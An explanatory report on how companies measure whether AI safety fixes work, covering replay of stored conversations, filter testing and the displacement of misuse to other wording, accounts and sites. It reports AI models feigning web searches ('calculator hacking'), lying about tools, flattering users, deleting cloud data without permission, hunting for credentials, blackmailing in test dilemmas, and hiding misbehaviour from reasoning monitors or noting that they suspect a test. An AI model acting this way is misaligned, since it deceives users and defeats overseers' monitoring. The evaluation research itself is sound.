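A company can test a filter without a control group by first running it silently, so that it records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Reviewers then check its decisions against a random sample of traffic. This shows how many dangerous answers the filter would catch and how many harmless ones it would block. It cannot show how users would respond to being blocked, because the filter isn't blocking anything yet. It also doesn't protect users during the silent run, so the run should last days rather than months.

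### Testing with the safeguard on and off

Evaluators can give the same requests to the same model twice, once with the safeguard and once without, so they don't have to withhold the safeguard from real users. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so any consistent difference comes from the safeguard. Testing a filter or system prompt this way takes little more than turning it off for one run, but to test retraining, the company has to keep the old version of the model.

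*SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI, applied this design to 18 chatbots. The safeguard was a system prompt that took account of teenage users. The researchers simulated 32,555 conversations with teenagers, some with the prompt and some without, using 983 variants of 106 scenarios.

Without the safety prompt, more than 80% of the chatbots became less safe when the simulated teenager pushed back against an answer. Failures to respect limits on diagnosing mental illness, advising on medication and discussing substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Evaluators who tested the safety prompt only on single, polite questions would not learn whether it helps in the conversations where chatbots are most likely to fail.

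The result also depends on which other protections are running. Suppose a new filter catches 60 of 100 dangerous answers when tested alone, but an older filter already catches 50 of those 60. Adding the new filter to the live system would stop only 10 more. The older filter should therefore stay on during the test. Replaying stored user conversations can bring the result closer to what would happen in real use.

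*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes a related comparison, in which companies routinely test two versions of each model, one that refuses nothing and one with all its safeguards, and publish both results. Results for the protected version alone are ambiguous, because a model that refuses nearly every request about chemical weapons might know a great deal about them or nothing useful. In the second case, a breach of its safeguards would matter little.

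The paper found that OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its o1 model, while Google had reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had reported only on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and had not said how often those versions refused.

To show why both results matter, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) estimated four models' dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a classifier labelled unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with 10–15%, so two models with similar knowledge had very different safeguards. The sample was small, and the researchers had no access to the unprotected models, so they had to infer the models' knowledge from the protected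 versions. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work, they call the thresholds they used to classify the models arbitrary.

One objection is that a company needs to show only that its model cannot do serious harm or that its safeguards reliably prevent it, not both. The paper answers that both results help with planning. Refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the same safeguards might hold on a more capable successor, and tests of the unprotected version show how much harm a breach would do. Another objection is that a model that refuses nothing is itself a security risk. The researchers accept this and propose strictly limiting access and, when publishing detailed results would be dangerous, sharing them confidentially with government institutes.

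The proposal, like the Frontier Model Forum's comparison with an unmitigated baseline, would help outsiders judge a model's safeguards as a whole, but not the effect of one fix made later.

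## Replaying earlier conversations through the changed model

A company that has kept the old version of its model can replay the same real conversations through the old and new versions and compare their answers. Williams and colleagues developed this method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, to make forecasts before a release, but it can also help judge a fix.

OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to and including that message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking. OpenAI then freezes the grader's instructions for each kind and counts how often it occurs in the replies to forecast its rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI applies the same instructions to real conversations with it to check the forecast.

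### Holding the conversations fixed

In the medicines example, the rate of dangerous answers fell from 50 per 100,000 conversations in March to 20 in May, and a viral video that faded in between would have brought it down to 40 without any retraining. Suppose the company replays each month's conversations through the version that users did not have that month:

| Conversations from | Old model | Retrained model |
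|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | 25 |
| May | 40 | 20 |

The retraining caused the 50% fall across each row, because the conversations in a row are identical. The 20% fall down each column comes from the change in questions, since the model stays the same. The figure of 40 is an estimate of what would have happened without the fix. The company can make this estimate without withholding the fix from anyone, which it would have to do in a randomised trial.

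The two rows can differ. If the retraining had worked especially well on the pair of medicines in the video, the fall would have been larger in March's conversations than in May's. In that case, May's row would be the better guide to how much the fix is helping current users.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 11 kinds of harmful content, such as hate and help with self-harm, and nine other behaviours, such as inventing facts. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts and chats with attached files. The researchers finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the real rates, and made the forecasts for earlier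 models retrospectively.

The comparison between replay and difficult prompts covers only 13 cases, in the nine categories that both methods could measure. Replay got the direction of change right in 12 of them (92%) and difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six failures of the difficult prompts were ties on extremist content, where no model gave a bad answer to any prompt. Replay was right in all five cases where only one method was right. Across all 20 categories, replay got the direction right for 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

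Replay was worse at predicting the size of a change. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change, but on average they were no better. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and replay was closer in 8 of those. It was closer in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed less. This is a weakness for judging fixes, because replay might show a change when a fix has had no effect.

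Some of the forecasts were very good and others badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

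The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast implied that this behavior would become about 85% rarer, but it became three times as common. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 as a fix for calculator hacking, replay would have suggested that the fix was very successful.

Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or about 6.7. An error of that size could make a useless fix appear to have cut the rate by a third.

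### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live product, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of the change in traffic by comparing the same model on old and new conversations. The second measures the error from the test environment by comparing the same model on the same traffic there and in the live product. Suppose the forecast is 25, the replay of new conversations gives 20 and the real rate is 40. The first ratio is 25/20, or 1.25, and the second is 20/40, or 0.5, so their product is 0.625. The test environment halved the estimated rate and the older conversations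 raised it by a quarter, so the errors partly cancel.

In OpenAI's data, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected it.

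Before relying on a replay, a company can check for this fault by replaying the old model's conversations through the old model and comparing the result with the rate recorded at the time. A large gap means the test environment is not realistic enough.

The company should also compare replays only with each other, not with live rates. In live use, harassment by ChatGPT rose from 56.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 63.4 with GPT-5.4. In replay, the rates were nearly the same, at 37.6 and 36.5. Comparing the replayed 36.5 with the live 56.0 would have suggested a 35% fall. Replaying both versions still doesn't remove every error. If the browser tool fails during the test, neither version can misuse it, so a real difference between them would not show up.

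### How much rates vary without a new model

In the weekly rates that Williams and colleagues tracked, the median category varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. This was not true of roughly the most changeable quarter of categories. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within deployments, and so may chance. If GPT-5's roughly 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week.

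A company can judge how much a fall in the rate after a fix means by making the same before-and-after comparison around earlier dates when it changed nothing. If the rate fell by 30% or more on 12 of 40 such dates, a 30% fall after the fix is unremarkable. An 80% fall would be much harder to dismiss if no earlier date showed a fall close to that size.

Replay avoids most of this problem, because both versions answer the same messages under the same settings. The variation still affects which conversations are chosen. The researchers sampled from the whole of each earlier deployment, and later concluded that sampling from the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

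### Judging a fix that is already in place

To judge its retraining, the medicines company would draw random samples of conversations from before and after the release. It would replay each conversation through both versions of the model, with the same system prompt and tools, and have a grader label the replies without knowing which version produced them. Replay cannot measure the effect of an account ban, because a ban changes who sends messages but not how the model answers them.

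Running the same conversations through both versions of the model can also reduce the sample needed. If the retrained model fails only on conversations where the old one also failed, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 16,000 conversations, instead of 47,000 in each of two separate samples. This reduction disappears if the two versions' failures are unrelated.

Replaying only the conversations that went wrong takes less work, because they are few and the company already has them, but it misses failures that occur only in the new version. Suppose the old version fails in 500 of a million conversations, and the new version fails in 150 of those 500 and in 100 others. A replay of the 500 shows a fall of 70%, but the true fall is 50%. A random sample of all the conversations includes the new failures, and auditing it may reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected.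 Williams and colleagues concluded that their audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, reached users.

Anthropic replayed past failures when it tried to make Claude less flattering when giving relationship advice. According to *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated grader had found flattery in 25% of such conversations. The company wrote training scenarios based on how users push back against Claude's advice. It then gave the new models parts of real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, which users had shared through the feedback button. Claude Opus 4.7 gave flattering replies half as often as Opus 4.6.

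The selection favours the new model, as it did in OpenAI's tests built from past failures. But the test also puts the new model at a disadvantage, because each model read the earlier flattering replies as its own, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. The 50% fall therefore describes hard cases and cannot be applied to the 25% rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot say how much the new training data contributed to the drop in flattery, because many other things changed between the models. Flattery fell in other kinds of advice too. The effect of the training may have carried over to them, but a general improvement in the model would have produced the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the new scenarios and one without, and replay the same conversations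 through both.

### Where replay fails

Replay stops after one reply, so if the retrained chatbot refuses a request, the grader records a success even if a real user would have reworded the request and got the answer. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But those forecasts were for ordinary traffic, and a fix aimed at deliberate misuse has to withstand repeated attempts.

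The stored conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies. A retrained chatbot might have directed the user to a pharmacist in its first answer and kept the conversation from going wrong, but replay may test it on the tenth message, after nine messages shaped by the old model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes mental-health tests that avoid this problem by using simulated users who respond to what the model writes, with a grader that checks every reply. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so they cannot replace replay for measuring how often failures occur.

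Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may need files and websites that have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to measure. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues asked a judge model to tell real turns from simulated ones in pairs. At first, the judge mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the second model could consult the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

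OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff through both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 30% to 69%. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common, which the total alone does not show.

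Part of that fall may be due to the monitor. It relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. The monitor could therefore have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour, and this kind of change in grader error makes a fix look better than it is.

In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra also wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model wrote this, the fall was 57%. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The problem seems smaller in ordinary chat, because a detector labelled 5.1% of replayed GPT-5.2 conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

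Old conversations cannot contain requests that became possible or popular only later, for instance after a new feature or a news event. Replaying conversations from after the fix covers these requests, but only once people start sending them.

Replays also cannot reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

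### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders without access to a company's stored conversations can replay public ones. WildChat is a collection of about 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with real rates in ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 when they replayed OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

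*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not nearly precise enough to confirm that a fix halved the rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks. WildChat has little material of that kind, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

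Outside researchers usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models across companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge the answers of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The researchers suggest that both methods may largely reflect general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A model could rise in such a ranking after a fix even if the behaviour the fix targeted had not changed.

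To use WildChat to test a particular fix, an outsider needs answers from both versions of the chatbot, and the developer may withdraw the old version the day it releases the new one. Researchers would therefore have to run the same conversations through the chatbot regularly and keep the answers. Even then, rare harms would be hard to track. ChatGPT's real rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was between 3.7 and 5.6 per 100,000 across the four models. If WildChat produced the same rate, 100,000 conversations would contain about five such replies, and a drop from five to zero would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

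## Checking whether misuse moved to other wording, accounts or products

Replay cannot show what people do after the changed model refuses them. Some give up, but others reword the request, open a new account or try another company's chatbot. Misuse that continues by another route in this way is called displacement. A company that measures only the route it closed will count every displaced case as a success.

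| Kind of displacement | Example | What reveals it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A user rephrases a request that a filter blocks | A random sample of all conversations, labelled by meaning and not by keyword | The developer |
| Account | A banned user opens a new account | Payment, phone or device details that match a banned account | The developer |
| Feature | A user moves from the chat window to the image tool | The same measure of prevalence in every feature | The developer, though outsiders can test each feature |
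| Product | A user moves to another company's chatbot or downloads a model | Activity on other services and in public forums | Other companies, and researchers where the activity is public |

The first three kinds are easier to measure. A random sample of everything the company's users do will catch misuse that has moved to other wording, accounts or features if the grader recognises it in its new form, but a sample only from where the company applied the fix will miss it. Grok, for example, is available on the social network X and through its own website and app, so a drop in misuse on X would not show that misuse had fallen on all three.

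Blocking one route to misuse can also reduce misuse through others. If a chatbot refuses to help with one kind of fraud, some users may not try other kinds because they assume it will refuse those too. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits, and a company that overlooks it will underestimate how much its fix reduced misuse.

### A measure from criminology

Police have a similar problem when patrols on one street may simply send burglars to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a measure called the weighted displacement quotient:

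quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the number of cases on the treated route, B is the number on the likely alternative, and C is a control that neither the fix nor any displacement should affect. 0 marks the period before the fix and 1 the period after.

Suppose a company adds a filter to stop its chatbot writing scam emails in English. The number it writes each month falls from 1,000 to 400 (A), while scam emails in other languages rise from 200 to 500 (B). Ordinary business emails stay at 10,000 (C). The quotient is

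(0.05 − 0.02) / (0.04 − 0.10) = 0.03 / −0.06 = −0.5

The filter removed 600 cases of misuse from A, but cases in B rose by 300, which offset half of the reduction. Total misuse fell by 25%, from 1,200 to 900, compared with 60% in the English figures alone.

The control accounts for changes in how much people use the product. If business emails had grown by a quarter, to 12,500, the company would have expected 1,250 scam emails in English and 250 in other languages without the filter. The filter would then have prevented 850 scam emails in English, and there would have been 250 more than expected in other languages, giving a quotient of −0.29.

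With C back at 10,000, other results for B would give these quotients:

| Cases in B after the fix | Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | −1.5 | B gained more cases than A lost |
| 500 | −0.5 | B gained half as many cases as A lost |
| 200 | 0 | No cases moved to B |
| 140 | 0.1 | B also fell, by a tenth as much as A |

These meanings apply only if the fix reduced misuse on the treated route. If A had risen to 1,200 and B had fallen to 100, the quotient would again be −0.5, even though the fix had failed. The company should therefore check the bottom half of the formula first. The quotient also attributes every extra case in B to the fix. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) therefore treats it as a sign that displacement may be present rather than a measure of its absolute size.

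The quotient has no margin of error, and it can swing wildly when the counts are small. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, propose using differences instead, with a separate control for each route:

net change = (change in A − change in A's control) + (change in B − change in B's control)

If the cases arise independently, the variance of the net change is the sum of all eight counts. If the two controls stayed at 1,000 and 200, the net change is −600 + 300 = −300, its variance is 4,500, and the 95% interval runs from 169 to 431 cases prevented. If every count were a hundredth as large, the quotient would still be −0.5, but the interval would run from 16 cases prevented to 10 cases added.

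This test needs controls about the same size as the routes they are compared with. If A fell from 100 cases to 90 and its control fell from 10 to 9, both would have fallen by 10%, but the result would be nine cases prevented by the fix. The interval is also too narrow when a few people each send hundreds of harmful requests, because those requests are not independent.

### Guessing where the misuse went

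Both measures require the evaluator to choose B in advance. If the company watches only other languages and the scammers switch to text messages, it will find no displacement. If it defines B as all 50,000 other writing requests, the extra 300 cases will be hard to detect, because two monthly totals would typically differ by about that much by chance.

Cahill studied crime around public housing that was being rebuilt in Milwaukee and Washington, using two rings around each site, one covering the first 1,000 feet and the other the next 1,000. The results for Milwaukee were mixed, while those for Washington mostly pointed to a diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime fell in the surrounding area too. A chatbot company can similarly check rewordings of the blocked request first, then related requests, then other features.

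The company can also follow the users it blocked. Suppose that of 1,000 people whose requests the filter blocked in its first week, 550 stopped, 250 reworded the request without success, 120 reworded it and succeeded, and 80 went to the image tool. The company would then know to examine the successful rewordings and the use of the image tool. It should measure displacement in later weeks, though, to avoid regression to the mean.

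A list of the available tools helps in checking whether misuse moved to another company's products. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists 11 kinds of technology that people use to make, spread or profit from nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images, from training data and apps to search engines and payment processors. Someone evaluating the removal of one app could use this list to identify the most likely substitutes.

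An area that receives displaced cases should never serve as the control, just as blocked users should not be in an experiment's untreated group. In an example from POP Center's *Step 48*, a guide for police analysts, crimes fall from 100 to 75 in a treated area and rise from 100 to 110 in the area next to it. An analyst who used the neighbouring area as the control would credit the police with preventing 35 crimes. If the 10 extra crimes moved there from the treated area, the police prevented only 15.

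### Requests in new wording

In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users began to misspell them. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014 that used any of 17 restricted hashtags or 672 altered spellings. The study scored each spelling by the number of letters added, removed or replaced relative to the original. Altered spellings became more common over time, especially those furthest from the originals. A filter built from the first misspellings would probably have missed many of the later ones.

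Twitter had not restricted these hashtags, so it served as a comparison. The share of posts with an altered spelling rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram after the ban, with no detectable change in a much smaller sample from Twitter. The difference makes the ban a likely cause, but a rising share can overstate how much posting moved to altered spellings. If posts with the original spellings fall from 900 to 100 while those with altered spellings stay at 100, the altered share rises from 10% to 50% even if nobody switched.

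Displaced content can also be worse than what it replaced. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes an earlier study of the same ban, which found that posts with altered spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. Bowers and Johnson's quotient would not show such a change unless the evaluator calculated it separately for each level of severity.

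A developer can test a fix against new wording before users try it, with variants that nobody used to build the fix. Holding back whole kinds of rewording is better than splitting the requests at random, which puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Suppose a company sorts 1,000 reworded requests into ten kinds, trains its filter on seven and tests it on all ten. If the filter blocks 95% of requests of the seven familiar kinds but 60% of the others, the 60% better predicts how it will handle untried wording. Once the team has used those failures to improve the filter, the next test needs new kinds of rewording.

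Anthropic found a similar gap when it tried to change how Claude behaves in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail or sabotage someone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test. Examples of good conduct cut the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%, and examples that also gave the reasons for it cut the rate to about 3%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise users on their own dilemmas worked as well on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it did better on the audits, which the original test alone would not have shown.

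A fix can also reach too far and block harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built a test for both errors. They put 15,314 harmful prompts to eight freely available models and kept 400 cases, 50 per model, in which the model had given usable harmful help. For each case, a language model then wrote 29 related prompts:

| Related prompts | Number | What a precise fix should do |
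|---|---|---|
| The same harmful request, paraphrased | 10 | Refuse |
| The same request translated, or with changed spelling, punctuation or capitals | 9 | Refuse |
| A harmless request with the same structure | 5 | Answer |
| A harmless request with the same alarming words | 5 | Answer |

The first score is the share of harmful prompts, including the original, that the model refuses, and the second is the share of harmless prompts it answers. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

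The researchers tested four fixes that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. Some fixes that blocked many of the harmful variants also made models refuse many of the harmless neighbours. The models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the unnecessary refusals. These results are less informative about determined misusers, who can keep trying until something works, because a language model wrote the variants without seeing which ones the fixes had blocked.

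A company can find wording that its testers did not think of by searching its traffic for groups of similar conversations that have grown since the fix. Software converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups conversations whose numbers are close together. Reviewers read a sample from the groups that grew fastest. If one group grows from 40 conversations a week to 900 just after a filter goes live, and half of the sampled conversations are harmful, the company has found a way around the filter that it had not considered.

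Most of the groups that grow will be harmless, since news stories and school holidays also change what people ask about, and among thousands of groups some will grow by chance.

### Banned users who return

One person can open ten accounts and be banned ten times, so a company can't tell from the number of bans how many people it has stopped. It can look for returning users by checking whether new accounts share payment cards, phone numbers or devices with banned ones.

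Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts and within 30 days finds new accounts that match 300 of them. Some matches will be relatives or colleagues who share a device, so the company should run the same check on 1,000 similar accounts that it did not ban. If 50 of those also match a new account, about 250 of the banned users have probably returned. The true number may be higher, since the check misses anyone who changes every detail it compares. Returning users may also behave better the second time, so the company still has to sample what the new accounts do.

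Returning users can distort other results too. On Instagram, Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers, defined as people with less than ten weeks in the eating-disorder community, used the most heavily altered spellings. The longer people stayed, the less they altered their spelling. The researchers suggest that some of these newcomers may have been banned users who had opened new accounts and wanted to avoid a second ban. If so, the study counted some returning users as new.

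### What happened after a deepfake site closed

Misuse that moves to another company's product does not appear in the developer's data, so researchers have to look for it in public sources. Sexual deepfakes, which show real people in invented sexual scenes, are a well-documented example. In February 2018, Reddit banned a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers who used AI to put celebrities' faces on pornographic performers. According to Ding and colleagues, many of its members moved to a new site called MrDeepfakes.

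The deepfake pornography site MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treats the vote and the closure as a single event and examines what happened on the anonymous message board 4chan and on two other sites, which it calls Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

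The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. On Websites A and B they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. For each deepfake section they built a synthetic control from the same site's other pornographic sections, which predicted what the deepfake section would have done without the vote and the closure. The table gives the average difference between the real figures and the predictions over the 23 weeks after the vote:

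| Site and section | Measure | Weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
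| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The researchers used placebo tests to check how unusual each gap was. They treated each ordinary section in turn as if it were the deepfake section, built a synthetic control for it, and compared the prediction errors before and after the vote. On Website A, the errors grew more for the deepfake section than for any of the 26 ordinary ones. If the vote and closure had had no effect, the chance of the deepfake section ranking first out of 27 would be 1 in 27, or 0.037.

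Only ten 4chan boards were suitable for the test, so the lowest p-value it could produce was 0.10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the result as significant because it reached that minimum, but it does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote.

Posts on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote, so the vote itself could not have started the increase. When the researchers moved the start of the analysis back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap was similar, at 763 posts a week. The rise therefore does not depend on the date they chose, but its cause is less certain. Users may have expected the American law or reacted to the British one. Better AI image tools could also have increased deepfakes everywhere, and a prediction based on ordinary pornography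 would not have allowed for that.

An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 a week if they were spread evenly over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the end, most of the new posts on Website A cannot be ones that MrDeepfakes members would otherwise have made on their old site. The later study did not trace individual users, so it could not show how many had moved.

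The measurements from the other two sites were less precise. On Website B, users choose their own labels, so some may have switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated" without changing what they posted. On 4chan, the researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the requests board and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of classmates, colleagues or partners. That supports using the board as a measure of demand, although the weekly count also includes replies.

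Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved deepfakes to other sites without reducing them overall. Their study is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not suppress deepfakes on these three sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increases. The researchers also found no sign that the sites were taking material down, so the results show how people reacted to news of a law, not to its enforcement.

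### Models that reappeared on another site

Removing tools for making deepfakes also raises the question of whether misuse moved elsewhere. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports almost 35,000 public models that imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai, a site where people share AI image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 models examined closely, 96% depicted women.

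In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. The ban could not remove copies that people already had. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that users could keep them on their own computers, share them privately or upload them elsewhere.

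404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort by users to copy the models to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, under names that hid their purpose. Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had a list of the models Civitai had deleted, with the hash of each file. A hash is a value calculated from a file's contents, and it is the same for every exact copy. 404 Media used this list and an index that the uploaders kept to trace more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

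Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so at most about a tenth had demonstrably reappeared, which corresponds to a quotient of roughly −0.1. The true share could be much higher, because the search covered only one site and hashes cannot identify altered copies. The number of models is also a poor measure of use. If the uploaders saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the models might account for most of the former downloads. But the disguised names would keep casual visitors from finding the copies. Comparing downloads of the same models on both sites would give a better estimate of how much use had moved.

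### How often displacement is only partial

Research on crime suggests that complete displacement is unusual. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 100 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. It found displacement in about a quarter of the tests for it, and about as often found a diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the measure's target. However, most of this research looked at nearby places, and AI misuse may move more easily than burglary because opening another website is less trouble than travelling to an unfamiliar district.

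Bans on online communities are a closer comparison. *Reddit Rehab* (2025), which summarises earlier studies, reports that about 20% of the affected accounts became inactive after Reddit closed several hateful forums in 2015, and that about 15% of affected users left for good after a larger round of bans in 2020. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) reports that users who stayed after the 2015 bans cut their hate speech by at least 80%. Most of the hate speech therefore did not move to other parts of Reddit.

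Some of it may have moved to other sites. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, examined Voat, a rival with looser rules, for 90 days before and after Reddit banned particular communities:

| Banned Reddit community | Interactions on Voat before | Interactions on Voat after |
|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate | 180 | 46,750 |
| GreatAwakening | 3,727 | 36,051 |
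| CringeAnarchy | 369 | 2,048 |

Ahmed did not match users across the two sites, so these figures do not measure how many people moved. Activity linked to CringeAnarchy had also begun to rise before the ban. Even so, increases this large are hard to explain without some displacement.

Mentions of moving were a poor guide to how much activity moved. After the FatPeopleHate ban, the number of interactions that mentioned moving between the sites rose from about 7 to about 260, but their share fell from 3.81% to 0.56% because total interactions grew even faster. Keyword searches added more error. Only 20% of the interactions that Ahmed's strictest search flagged were about moving, and the search found only 13% of all the interactions that were.

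The people who do move may also become more extreme. Ahmed cites research on two communities that left Reddit for their own websites, where participation fell but some of the content became more extreme. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) adds that research on bans has tended to neglect existing users of the sites that newcomers join.

Other members may give up the habit. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) followed a Reddit forum for people trying to leave misogynist online movements. After Reddit banned one such community, r/MGTOW, the recovery forum stayed busier than before the ban, although its activity gradually declined. The paper concludes that bans lead some members to seek support, but several of the changes it measured were small enough to be due to chance.

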